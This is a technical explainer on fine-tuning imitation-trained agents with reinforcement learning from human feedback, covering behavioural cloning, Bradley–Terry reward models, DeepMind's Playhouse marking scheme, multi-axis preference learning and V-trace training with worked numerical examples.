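# Fine-tuning an imitation-trained agent with reinforcement learning on a reward model learned from human judgements

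## What is the method, and what problem does it solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains artificial agents on tasks where people can judge performance but no one can write a formula to score it. An agent is a trained system that receives observations and chooses actions step by step, for example in a video game, a simulated house, a robot body or an exchange of text. Usually, the agent first learns to act by copying recorded human behaviour. People then judge how well it acts, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the agent more likely to do what the network scores highly.

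Suppose someone in a simulated house asks an agent to set a cup down near them. A program that scored the outcome would have to handle every wording of the request and every way of fulfilling or botching it, ignore the colour of the cup, and decide how close counts as near. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) uses this request to explain why ordinary reinforcement learning, which depends on a precise reward that takes little computation, is hard to apply to open-ended everyday behaviour. Yet a person can show the agent what to do, and a person watching can tell whether the agent has done it.

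Scoring programs also make mistakes on simpler requests, as the same team found with an earlier agent, described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). A script that tests lifting has to specify how high the object must go, and the right height for a table is unclear. A script that tests colour naming has to accept "cyan" and "sky blue" as well as "blue". Correcting the script for counting questions could change the measured score by up to 30%. The researchers used these scripts only for testing, and warned that the same flaws in a training reward would make agents less robust and less natural.

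### Learning by copying

Training changes an agent's policy: the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action after what the agent has observed. One attempt at a task, or part of one, yields a trajectory, which is the sequence of observations and actions. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of a person doing the task. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains the policy to predict, at each step of a demonstration, the action that the person took. For a batch of $B$ demonstrations the quantity to minimise is

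$$L^{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the network, $a_{n,t}$ for the demonstrator's action at step $t$ of demonstration $n$, and $o_{n,\le t}$ for everything observed up to that step. In words, the loss is the negative log-probability that the policy gives to what the demonstrators did.

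For example, the person in a demonstration might take two actions, first grasping the cup and then putting it on the table beside the speaker. If the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is $-\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.25 = 0.22 + 1.39 = 1.61$. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.80, mostly because the second action, which started out unlikely, has become more probable.

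The imitation loss does not account for how much an error matters. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the left and right sides of the table incurs a loss of 0.69 for that choice, and so does a policy that splits it evenly between the table and the floor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raised the same problem for text, where the loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

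The loss also has a reading in terms of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over actions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, and is zero when the distributions are identical. If demonstrators choose evenly between two actions and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) derives the BC loss from the divergence between the demonstrators' trajectories and the policy's. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio separates out a term for the demonstrators' own behaviour and terms for how the simulated room responds. None of these depend on the policy's weights, so they can be dropped, leaving the loss above. The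 method later uses KL divergence again to measure how far further training has moved the policy from its cloned starting point.

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behavioural cloning. The observation is the text so far, and each action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used "supervised fine-tuning" and "behavioural cloning" as synonyms in *WebGPT*, where they taught a language model to answer questions by searching the web. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the same negative log-probability formula for an expert answer given its prompt.

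Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by letting it act and making actions that lead to higher reward more likely. Its objective is the average reward over trajectories $\tau$ that the policy itself produces:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes imitation by cloning as an RL update in which every action comes from the demonstrator and has a weight of 1. In ordinary RL, the actions come from the policy being trained, and their weights depend on how good the outcome was. An RL update can therefore lower an action's probability as well as raise it, as long as there is a source of reward.

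### The five steps

A reward model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. It is a network trained on the judgements of raters, the people who assess an agent's behaviour, and it can score behaviour that no rater has seen. The Interactive Agents Team (2022) used this method in the Playhouse, a simulated house with several rooms.

1. Clone the demonstrations. Two people entered the Playhouse together. One of them, the setter, made up tasks and questions, and the other, the solver, carried them out. BC on these recordings produced the first agent. People have to be able to do the task for this step to work.

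2. Let the agent act. People played the setter again, this time with the cloned agent as solver. In some sessions a second person watched over the agent, took the controls when it was failing and handed them back once the task was done.

3. Collect judgements. Raters watched recordings through the solver's eyes and marked moments of progress or regression. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and wandering into another room a negative one. Raters made about 14 marks per five-minute episode and some 5.1 million in all, over 364,690 episodes. They did not have to perform the task, only to recognise whether it was going well.

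4. Fit the reward model. The network learned to give a higher score after a positive mark than before it, and a lower score after a negative one, by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns differences in score into probabilities of preference. This step uses the marks already collected and asks nothing more of the raters.

5. Run RL from the cloned policy. The new agent started with the cloned agent's weights and practised in recreated episodes, where the software replayed the recorded setter's words and movements. Its reward at each moment was the change in the reward model's score. No person took part in this training, though people came back afterwards to test the agent live.

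The division of labour looks much the same in text. To make OpenAI's InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors' demonstrations went into a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts, and their rankings of model outputs went into a reward-model set of 33,000. The RL stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Teams can also repeat the cycle by collecting new judgements on the improved policy and refitting the reward model, although most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from the supervised policies.

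A reward model can also be used without RL. The best WebGPT system replaced the fifth step with best-of-n, which meant sampling several answers from the fixed cloned policy and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest.

### Why imitation and judgement need each other

Cloning on its own has no signal for doing better than the data. Its loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the demonstrators, including careless ones, and small errors can lead the agent into situations that no demonstration covers. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, held that imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance. Nakano and colleagues thought a cloned policy may beat the people it copies by some margin because it may be less noisy, but is unlikely to get far beyond them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical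 lessons from training language models, argues that the limit depends on the type of task, because imitation can teach anything that people can demonstrate but not what they can only judge.

Training on judgements alone has the opposite problem, because an agent that starts from random behaviour does very little worth judging. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a DeepMind paper, considers an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A rater would watch roughly 1,000 attempts to see one success and give every failure the same verdict. A yes-or-no verdict can carry no more information than its entropy, which is about 0.011 bits at that success rate and 1 bit, nearly 90 times as much, when half the attempts succeed. The researchers granted that a rater can still compare a bad failure with a worse one, but they expected learning to stall early and to take up a great deal of raters' time.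 Their follow-up paper added that people are more willing to keep interacting with an agent that shows some rudimentary intelligence.

How much it matters to train the agent by imitation first depends on the task. Human judgements alone have been enough to train agents for some games and simulated robots, and the modern version of the method began with those tasks.

### From Atari to language models and simulated houses

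*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used no demonstrations. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, while the reward model and the policy trained side by side. The method was meant for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. The raters judged less than 1% of what the agents did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

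Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations before this procedure because, they argued, random exploration shows the rater too little variety for useful feedback, and comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour. They trained the first policy on an expert player's recorded Atari games, and the reward model on comparisons of clips from that policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two games where rewards are hard to find by chance, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. This is good evidence that the method can fail when it starts from a random policy, although in most of their experiments a program that read the true game score stood in for the human rater. Their cloning loss differed from the one above, so the combination does not depend on one particular imitation loss. Theirs pushed the estimated value of the expert's action above that of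 every other action by a fixed margin.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from GPT-2, which had already learned to predict human-written text, and penalised the policy for diverging from that starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from single tasks to a wide range of instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and RL as the standard framework for language models, and also cover newer methods that do without a separate reward model. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning,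 the imitation stage, as the common way to initialise a policy before training on preferences or rewards, so the newer methods have not made it obsolete.

DeepMind's work in simulated houses introduced the stages one at a time. For the 2020 agents, the researchers recorded 610,608 episodes of two people playing setter and solver in a virtual playroom, about two years of interaction. These agents used some RL, but its reward trained them to imitate people and did not use raters' judgements. A second network learned to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a person's, and the agent earned reward for being hard to distinguish.

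In 2021 the team moved to the larger Playhouse, recorded 2.94 years of play and dropped reinforcement learning. The new agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), learned by behavioural cloning and an auxiliary task of matching images to the accompanying language. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2021) reported that people rated over 70% of its live interactions a success, which is 75% of the human rate in the same role. The technical paper's abstract gives 75% as the success rate itself, but its results section agrees with the lower figure. MIA could not clear a table when told to, since its data contained no such command, but around one hour of new demonstrations brought it close to its best performance on the task.

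Larger datasets and larger networks both raised MIA's success rate as judged by people, and the team expected more demonstrations to help further. Still, it regarded MIA as a foundation, a "behavioural prior" competent enough for people to correct, and left that correction to later work. In the 2022 follow-up, raters compared moments within a single session. The team could not directly reuse the paired-clip comparisons from Atari because two free-form sessions in the Playhouse differ in their rooms, dialogue and tasks, so a rater has no good way to judge which went better.

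## How are human judgements turned into a reward?

A rater picks one clip over another, or marks a moment as progress, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every step. To produce one, researchers assume that each piece of behaviour has a hidden score and that raters usually favour the higher one. They then train a network to assign scores that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible.

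### Choosing between two clips

Ibarz and colleagues cut recordings of Atari play into clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each, and showed them to the rater in pairs. The rater could prefer clip A, prefer clip B, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't be compared. The researchers threw out the incomparable pairs and stored every other answer as a label $(\mu_A,\mu_B)$, which is (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

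Their reward model $\hat r$ takes one observation $o$, a stack of four game frames, and outputs a number. The label does not reveal which of the 25 steps decided the rater's choice, so the score of a clip is the sum over all of them:

$$S_A=\sum_{o\in A}\hat r(o),\qquad S_B=\sum_{o\in B}\hat r(o)$$

A softmax then turns the two scores into the probability that the rater prefers A. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

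$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_A-S_B)}}=\sigma(S_A-S_B)$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{S_A}$ gives the second form, the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

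The loss for one pair is the cross-entropy between the label and the predicted probabilities:

$$L=-\mu_A\ln P(A\succ B)-\mu_B\ln P(B\succ A)$$

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The slope of the loss with respect to $S_A$ is $P(A\succ B)-\mu_A$, which is −0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, so an unexpected choice produces a gradient almost three times as large as an expected one. Because $S_A$ is a plain sum, the gradient is the same for the reward at each of the clip's 25 steps. The model learns to reward the event that mattered, such as hitting an enemy ship, only after many comparisons in which that event appears in the preferred clip and the rest of the scenery appears in both.

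Christiano and colleagues asked raters to compare clips rather than score each one because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both approaches with a program in place of the rater. On simulated robots, a model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the software had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither model was consistently better.

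The reward model learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to the clip's length. Their contractors answered in three to five seconds.

### What the sum assumes about raters

Adding up the rewards in a clip assumes that people judge the clip by what happens in it, regardless of when. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a case where this looks wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers a clip's total, so the first clip scores higher, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The paper proposes that raters respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour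 falls short of the best available from that position, and reports better results with that assumption. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), points out that if raters do judge by regret, a model fitted on the summed-reward assumption learns how good each action is compared with the best one available, rather than the reward.

Instructions can bring raters closer to the assumption. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only events visible in the clip, ignoring how the agent had got into its situation and whether it had more lives left. A clip that began after the agent's death counted as average play, but one that showed the death counted as bad. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. For a simulated hopping robot, they were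 told to judge movement to the right first and use height as a tie-breaker. Ibarz and colleagues also told their contractors to judge only the visible outcome. When instructions are this specific, some of the reward comes from whoever wrote them.

### An arbitrary scale

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 3 to the reward for every step raises both clips' scores by 75, so the difference stays the same. Liu and colleagues make the same point about language models, where raters compare two answers to one prompt and only the difference between the answers' scores is identifiable. Raising the scores of all answers to a single prompt by the same amount has no effect on the loss, so an answer that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

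Doubling every reward in the example above raises A's predicted chance of being chosen from 73% to 88%. If raters sometimes choose the lower-scoring clip, the data can show which figure is more accurate. The unit of reward then reflects how consistent the raters are, not points in the game. If their choices are perfectly consistent, each doubling reduces the loss a little more, so there is no best multiplier. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) adds a penalty on large weights for this reason. It uses data on people choosing between a small sum today and ten dollars later, and some participants may follow a rule without exception, which would make the fitted weights grow without limit.

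Ibarz and colleagues treated the scale of the reward model's output as arbitrary. Every 100,000 agent steps, they shifted and rescaled the output so that, over the clips judged so far, its mean was 0 and its standard deviation was 0.05, a value they found by experiment. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of clips, but the reinforcement learning algorithm is very sensitive to the size of its rewards, and training can become unstable if they drift.

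A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, and rescaling the reward cannot recover the size of the difference. The same researchers point out that comparing a clip worth 10 points with one worth 11 produces the same label as comparing it with one worth 100. The model can learn that 100 is far better than 11 only if its training data also includes comparisons that link the two.

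### Why ties put a floor under the loss

For a tie, the label is (0.5, 0.5) and the loss becomes

$$L=-\tfrac12\ln p-\tfrac12\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that A wins. The expression is smallest when $p=\tfrac12$, and there it equals $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Even a model that predicts the tie perfectly incurs this loss, because the label itself is a fifty-fifty split. What training can remove is the excess above the floor, which is the KL divergence between the label and the prediction. If 40% of the labels are ties, the average loss cannot fall below $0.4\times0.693=0.277$.

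Games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, have high loss floors because most pairs of clips contain no reward at all. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model's loss came close to the floor in both. In the racing game *Enduro*, the loss stayed at more than four times the floor, yet the agent learned to play well. *Enduro* awards points continuously for speed, so the program that stood in for the rater picked a winner even when two clips differed by a single point. The reward model failed to separate these near-identical clips but learned that crashes were bad. A reward model with a high loss may therefore still be useful, since it may be failing only on distinctions that hardly matter.

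Some teams discard ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a video generator on human preferences, notes that the standard loss function for clear winners and losers often leaves a sizeable gap between the scores of tied videos. Its alternative predicts whether a video will win, lose or tie, which pulls the scores of tied videos together while keeping wide margins for decisive wins.

### Comparing moments within one episode

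Free-form sessions in DeepMind's Playhouse differ too much to be compared this way. One solution would be to run the same interaction twice, with the agent behaving differently each time. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers this impractical in many settings because a robot's surroundings are hard to reset and long interactions diverge even when they start identically. This is easier with text because a language model can answer the same prompt twice.

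The Interactive Agents Team's solution, inter-temporal Bradley–Terry modelling, compares two moments from the same episode. If a rater marks progress between them, the team treats this as a preference for the later moment. The network outputs a utility $U(x_{\le t})$, one number for everything seen and said up to time $t$. It needs the whole history because holding a duck is progress only if someone has asked for the duck.

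The pseudocode in the paper's appendix goes through every pair of times $t_1\le t_2$ in an episode. It computes the utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ and chooses a loss according to the marks that lie between them:

$$L=\begin{cases}-\ln\sigma(u_2-u_1) & \text{only positive marks}\\[2pt] -\ln\sigma(u_1-u_2) & \text{only negative marks}\\[2pt] C\,(u_2-u_1)^2 & \text{no marks}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model's utility is 0.2 before the agent picks up the duck and 1.4 afterwards, with one positive mark in between. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(1.2)=0.263$. If the two utilities were reversed, the loss would be $-\ln\sigma(-1.2)=1.463$. If the mark were negative, the two losses would be swapped.

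The third case penalises changes in utility across stretches without marks. A change of 0.3 adds $0.09\,C$ to the loss, where the constant $C$ sets the weight of this penalty. Pairs with both positive and negative marks between them do not count. If the agent picks up the duck and then drops it, for example, the marks do not show whether the situation is better or worse at the end than at the start.

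A single mark yields comparisons between many pairs of moments. For example, if an episode has six recorded moments and one positive mark between the third and fourth, nine pairs span the mark and six do not. The nine push the later utilities above the earlier ones, and the six keep the utility flat on each side, so the fitted curve should look like a step at the mark.

Equation 1 in the paper gives a different loss from the pseudocode. It contains the log-probability of the *wrong* order, without a minus sign. Minimising it pushes the utilities in the right direction, but it has no lower limit. The example above gives −1.463, and a wider gap would always give a lower value. The pseudocode uses the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which levels off at zero once the utilities clearly give the right order.

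The reward at each step is the change in utility, so $u_2-u_1$ is the sum of the rewards between the two moments, just as $S_A$ is the sum over a clip in clip comparisons. Mathematically, a positive mark is a win for that stretch of the episode over an imaginary clip with a total reward of zero. Zero therefore means no progress either way, a meaning it doesn't have in clip comparisons. The rater also judges directly whether the situation has improved, so they could give a negative mark to a car heading for a wall before it crashes.

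### Evidence that people agree within an episode

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind asked raters to draw a curve of a robot's progress while they scrolled through a video, which let one person label hundreds of frames a minute. The raters agreed well about which moments of an episode were better than others, but their curves often differed in overall scale.

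The researchers therefore used the curves mainly for ranking. Whenever a curve put one frame at least 0.2 above another, on a scale from 0 to 1, a penalty applied unless the reward model scored the higher frame at least 0.1 above the lower one. This penalty is zero once the gap reaches 0.1, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. A second term required frames that the rater had drawn as successes to score above 0.9 and all others to score below 0.7, which gives different episodes a common reference point that marks in the Playhouse lack. Cabi and colleagues warned that the format would not suit tasks in which varying speed matters, or repetitive movements such as walking, where one moment is no further along than another.

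*Rank2Reward* (2024) replaces human raters with the order of frames in an expert's video. It applies the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of frames and treats the later frame as the preferred one. These labels are correct only while the expert keeps making progress. In a recording of a failed attempt, the later frame may not be the better one.

### The Playhouse marks and the network trained on them

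Playhouse raters were instructed to give a positive mark for progress, when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to doing so, and a negative mark for regression, when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant to the instruction, such as knocking over other objects. They also had to mark every utterance, positively if it was both correct and relevant. For example, if a solver was told to put the ball in the box and asked whether that meant the white or the red ball, it received a positive mark because the question was relevant.

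The Interactive Agents Team had raters mark three kinds of episode: sessions with the cloned agent alone, recordings of two people playing together, and sessions in which a second person took over from a failing agent. The recordings of two people supplied long stretches of good behaviour, and the takeover sessions contained mistakes followed by corrections. Most episodes had only one rater, and the average was 1.2, so the dataset captures the variety of behaviour far better than agreement between raters.

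The reward model has the same architecture as the agent. A series of convolutional blocks processes the image, a transformer combines the result with the words, and a recurrent memory carries information from one moment to the next. The agent has 71 million parameters, and the reward model adds a small output layer for the utility. It starts with the weights of the agent trained by behavioural cloning, so it can already recognise objects and relate them to language before it is trained on any marks.

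Training the reward model also used two other losses throughout, each with the same weight as the loss on the marks. One was behavioural cloning on the recordings of people playing together, and the other was the matching task from MIA's training, in which the network predicts whether an image and a piece of language come from the same recording. The team reports that both improved the reward model. A similar idea worked less well for Ibarz and colleagues in Atari, where copying the policy's weights into the reward model made training unstable. The two projects differ too much to tell why. The Atari network was small, with four convolutional layers and a layer of 64 units, and it had a few thousand comparisons to learn from.

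Recordings contain a limited range of failures, so the team created more. With a probability of 0.33 per episode, it replaced either the setter's instruction with one from another episode or the solver's words with an unrelated utterance. A successful delivery of the orange duck, for example, becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to counting the chairs. Without such examples, a network could do well by rewarding any purposeful handling of objects, whatever the request. Ibarz and colleagues also generated labels without raters, by pairing clips of the early agent with clips from the expert's demonstrations and labelling the expert's clips as better. This worked badly in *Breakout* because the demonstrations were poor.

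*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction swap for robots and adds another artificial failure by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. Its model learns from more than a million recordings and combines two kinds of label. It predicts how much of the task is complete at each frame of an expert recording, and which of two recordings carries out the instruction better. The comparisons make failed attempts usable, since it is hard to say how complete a failure is but easy to say that a success is better.

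The team shows examples from Playhouse episodes held back from training, and the rewards in them look sensible. When the instruction was to make a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell as it grabbed a red one. When the researchers substituted wrong answers to a question, the reward turned negative, and it was more negative for incoherent answers than for plausible ones. These are selected examples, so they show that the reward model can judge behaviour sensibly, but not how often it does.

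The team also trained a model to predict the marks directly. It classified each time step as positive, negative or unmarked, given the marks before it, and its sampled predictions of 1, −1 or 0 served as the reward. The resulting agent beat the cloned one but was significantly worse than the agent trained on utilities. A plausible reason is that the classifier has to predict the exact step at which a rater clicked, even though a click half a second later would mean the same thing, while comparing moments requires only their order.

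The marks are also unweighted, so delivering the duck counts as much as picking it up, and raters tend to judge what has just happened. The team warned that this could make agents short-sighted. For example, if an agent has to move a box to reach the duck, a rater may mark that step as irrelevant, and the agent may learn not to move the box.

### Letting raters name what they judge

Whether raters compare clips or give them marks, they have to combine every consideration into one verdict. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail when a robot has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. In one attempt the robot might use its gripper fingers instead, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. If half the raters prefer each attempt, a Bradley–Terry model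 fits their judgements best by giving the two equal scores, and it learns nothing about hygiene or about dropping things.

In Freeform Preference Learning, the rater watches two complete attempts side by side and judges them separately on several axes, such as speed, smoothness or damage to the toast. For the toast task, raters wrote the axes in their own words. For the other three real-robot tasks (laying a table, folding shorts and putting a cube into a bowl), the researchers fixed the axes beforehand. Each axis $l_k$ contributes its own Bradley–Terry term to the loss for a pair of attempts $A$ and $B$:

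$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\sigma\Big((2y_k-1)\big[r(A,l_k)-r(B,l_k)\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if the rater prefers $A$ on that axis and 0 if the rater prefers $B$, so the factor $2y_k-1$ only sets the sign. In the toast example, the model can now learn that one attempt was cleaner and the other plated the toast better, without these judgements conflicting.

A single network, a pretrained vision-language model with four billion parameters, scores all the axes. Its prompt contains a request for the score on one axis, followed by images from the robot's two cameras. Because the prompt names the axis in ordinary text, axes such as "speed", "fast" and "efficient" can share the network's pretrained knowledge of what those words mean, which would not be possible with a separate network for each axis. The network scores the attempt so far at every sampled time step, and the sum of these scores is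 the attempt's score on that axis. The researchers dropped ties and normalised the scores on each axis by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

On the toast task, raters made 1,477 comparisons of 295 pairs of attempts, about five per pair, using 41 labels in total. Across the project, a judgement on one axis took a little over half as long as a single overall verdict, because raters could give several answers from one viewing. At that rate, five judgements on a pair would take roughly 2.7 times as long as one overall verdict.

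The extra detail may also help the reward model give reward at the right moments. In one table-laying attempt, the scores on the individual axes changed around when the robot placed the plates, cup and cutlery. A model trained on overall preferences produced a large spike near the end, when the robot was completing nothing important. This is only one example, but policies trained on the separate axes also succeeded more often on the real robots.

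### What each format asks and can express

| Format | What the rater does | What the answer conveys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip comparison | Watches two clips of one or two seconds and picks one | Which clip is better overall | How much better, and why |
| Marks within an episode | Scans a five-minute recording and clicks on key moments | When things improved or got worse | The size of each change, and how episodes compare |
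| Progress curve | Draws a line while scrolling through a video | How far along the task is at each frame | A scale that raters share |
| Comparison on named axes | Watches two whole attempts and answers once per axis | Which attempt is better in each respect | How to weigh one respect against another |

No experiment has run all four formats with human raters on the same task. In the broadest comparison, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) generated six kinds of feedback from the true reward in ten simulated tasks. It used a squared-error loss for ratings from 1 to 10, which pulls the summed reward of a segment towards its rating. It used the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, treating an improved segment as better than the original and expert behaviour as better than random behaviour. Descriptions, which assign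 one value to a group of similar situations, generally gave the best results. But the simulation computed those values by averaging the true reward over each group, which a person would find much harder than picking the better of two clips. The result indicates how much a format could convey if raters made no mistakes, not how well people can use it.

The choice of format also determines who makes the trade-offs. With an overall comparison, the rater weighs speed against care every time, without having to say how. With separate axes, someone must still decide how to weigh the scores, because ordinary reinforcement learning requires a single number. Torne and colleagues avoid adding the scores together by including the desired score on each axis in the policy's instructions, so the robot's operator decides how fast and how careful it should be.

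## How is the agent trained on the reward model without losing what it learned by imitation?

A reward model can score any behaviour, but its scores are reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have judged. People judge what the current policy does, so *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls human feedback "local". Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that behaviour, and it may also erode skills that the practice episodes rarely require. Training therefore has to raise the reward while keeping the agent close to the human behaviour it has copied.

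### Rewarding each change in utility

In DeepMind's Playhouse, the reward at each step is the change in the reward model's utility, $r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the utilities in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t=(U_1-U_0)+(U_2-U_1)+\dots+(U_T-U_{T-1})=U_T-U_0$$

Suppose the utility rises from 0.2 to 1.4 when the agent picks up the duck. If the agent drops the duck and picks it up again, its rewards are +1.2, −1.2 and +1.2. The total is 1.2, the same as for picking it up once. With a fixed bonus for every pick-up, the agent would receive the bonus twice.

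The cancellation is exact only if a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. The Interactive Agents Team used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.96, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.96. If the agent gains a reward of 1 now and loses it 25 steps later, the loss counts for only $0.96^{25} \approx 0.36$, which leaves a net gain of 0.64.

Collecting the terms for each utility shows what the discounted sum measures:

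$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}U_t+\gamma^{T-1}U_T-U_0$$

The weights on the later utilities add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of future utility, minus the present utility. The agent learns to raise its average utility over the near future, with half the weight on the next 17 steps.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that the cloned agent MIA, whose architecture the new agent shares, received 3.75 observations a second. At that rate, 17 steps last about 4.5 seconds. In the recordings of two people, an instruction took 39 seconds on average, or 146 steps, and a reward 146 steps away is discounted to 0.3% of its value.

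The discount limits which detours are worthwhile. If the reward model deducts 0.5 for moving a box out of the way, and doing so leads to an extra reward of 1 later, the detour is worthwhile only if that reward comes within about 17 steps. This adds to any short-sightedness that the agent picks up from its raters. Two things probably reduce this effect. Raters mark intermediate progress, so rewards often come before the task is finished. The cloned agent could also already carry out purposeful sequences lasting a minute, so RL did not have to discover them from distant rewards.

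### One objective for imitation and reward

For RL, the cloned agent gains one extra output, which predicts the discounted reward still to come. Training then minimises a weighted sum of losses:

$$L=L^{\mathrm{BC}}_{\mathrm{move}}+5L^{\mathrm{BC}}_{\mathrm{lang}}+L^{\mathrm{match}}+0.5L^{\mathrm{RL}}_{\mathrm{move}}+0.1L^{\mathrm{RL}}_{\mathrm{lang}}+L^{\mathrm{value}}+0.001L^{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{speak}}$$

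Each update combines 96 sequences from recordings of two people with 96 from the agent's own practice, each 50 steps long. The BC and matching losses use the human recordings, while the RL and value losses use the agent's practice.

The RL terms come from V-trace, an algorithm that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, designed for training across many machines. Some machines, the actors, run the agent and send its trajectories to a learner, which updates the policy. By the time a trajectory arrives, the learner's policy $\pi$ may be several updates ahead of the policy $\mu$ that chose the actions. V-trace corrects for this lag by changing the policy's weights in the direction

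$$\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)\,\big[r_t+\gamma v_{t+1}-V(x_t)\big],\qquad \rho_t=\min\!\left(\bar\rho,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid x_t)}\right)$$

The bracket measures how much better the outcome was than the agent predicted. If the agent expected a total reward of 0.5, received 0.3 at once and now expects 0.6 more, the bracket is $0.3+0.96\times0.6-0.5=0.376$. This is positive, so the action becomes more likely. If the actor chose the action with probability 0.4 and the learner's policy now gives it probability 0.2, $\rho_t$ is 0.5 and the action counts half as much in the update. The cap $\bar\rho$ keeps an action that has become much more likely from dominating the update.

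The estimate $v_{t+1}$ combines predictions with the rewards that followed. Working backwards from the end of the sequence,

$$v_t=V(x_t)+\rho_t\big[r_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\big]+\gamma c_t\big[v_{t+1}-V(x_{t+1})\big]$$

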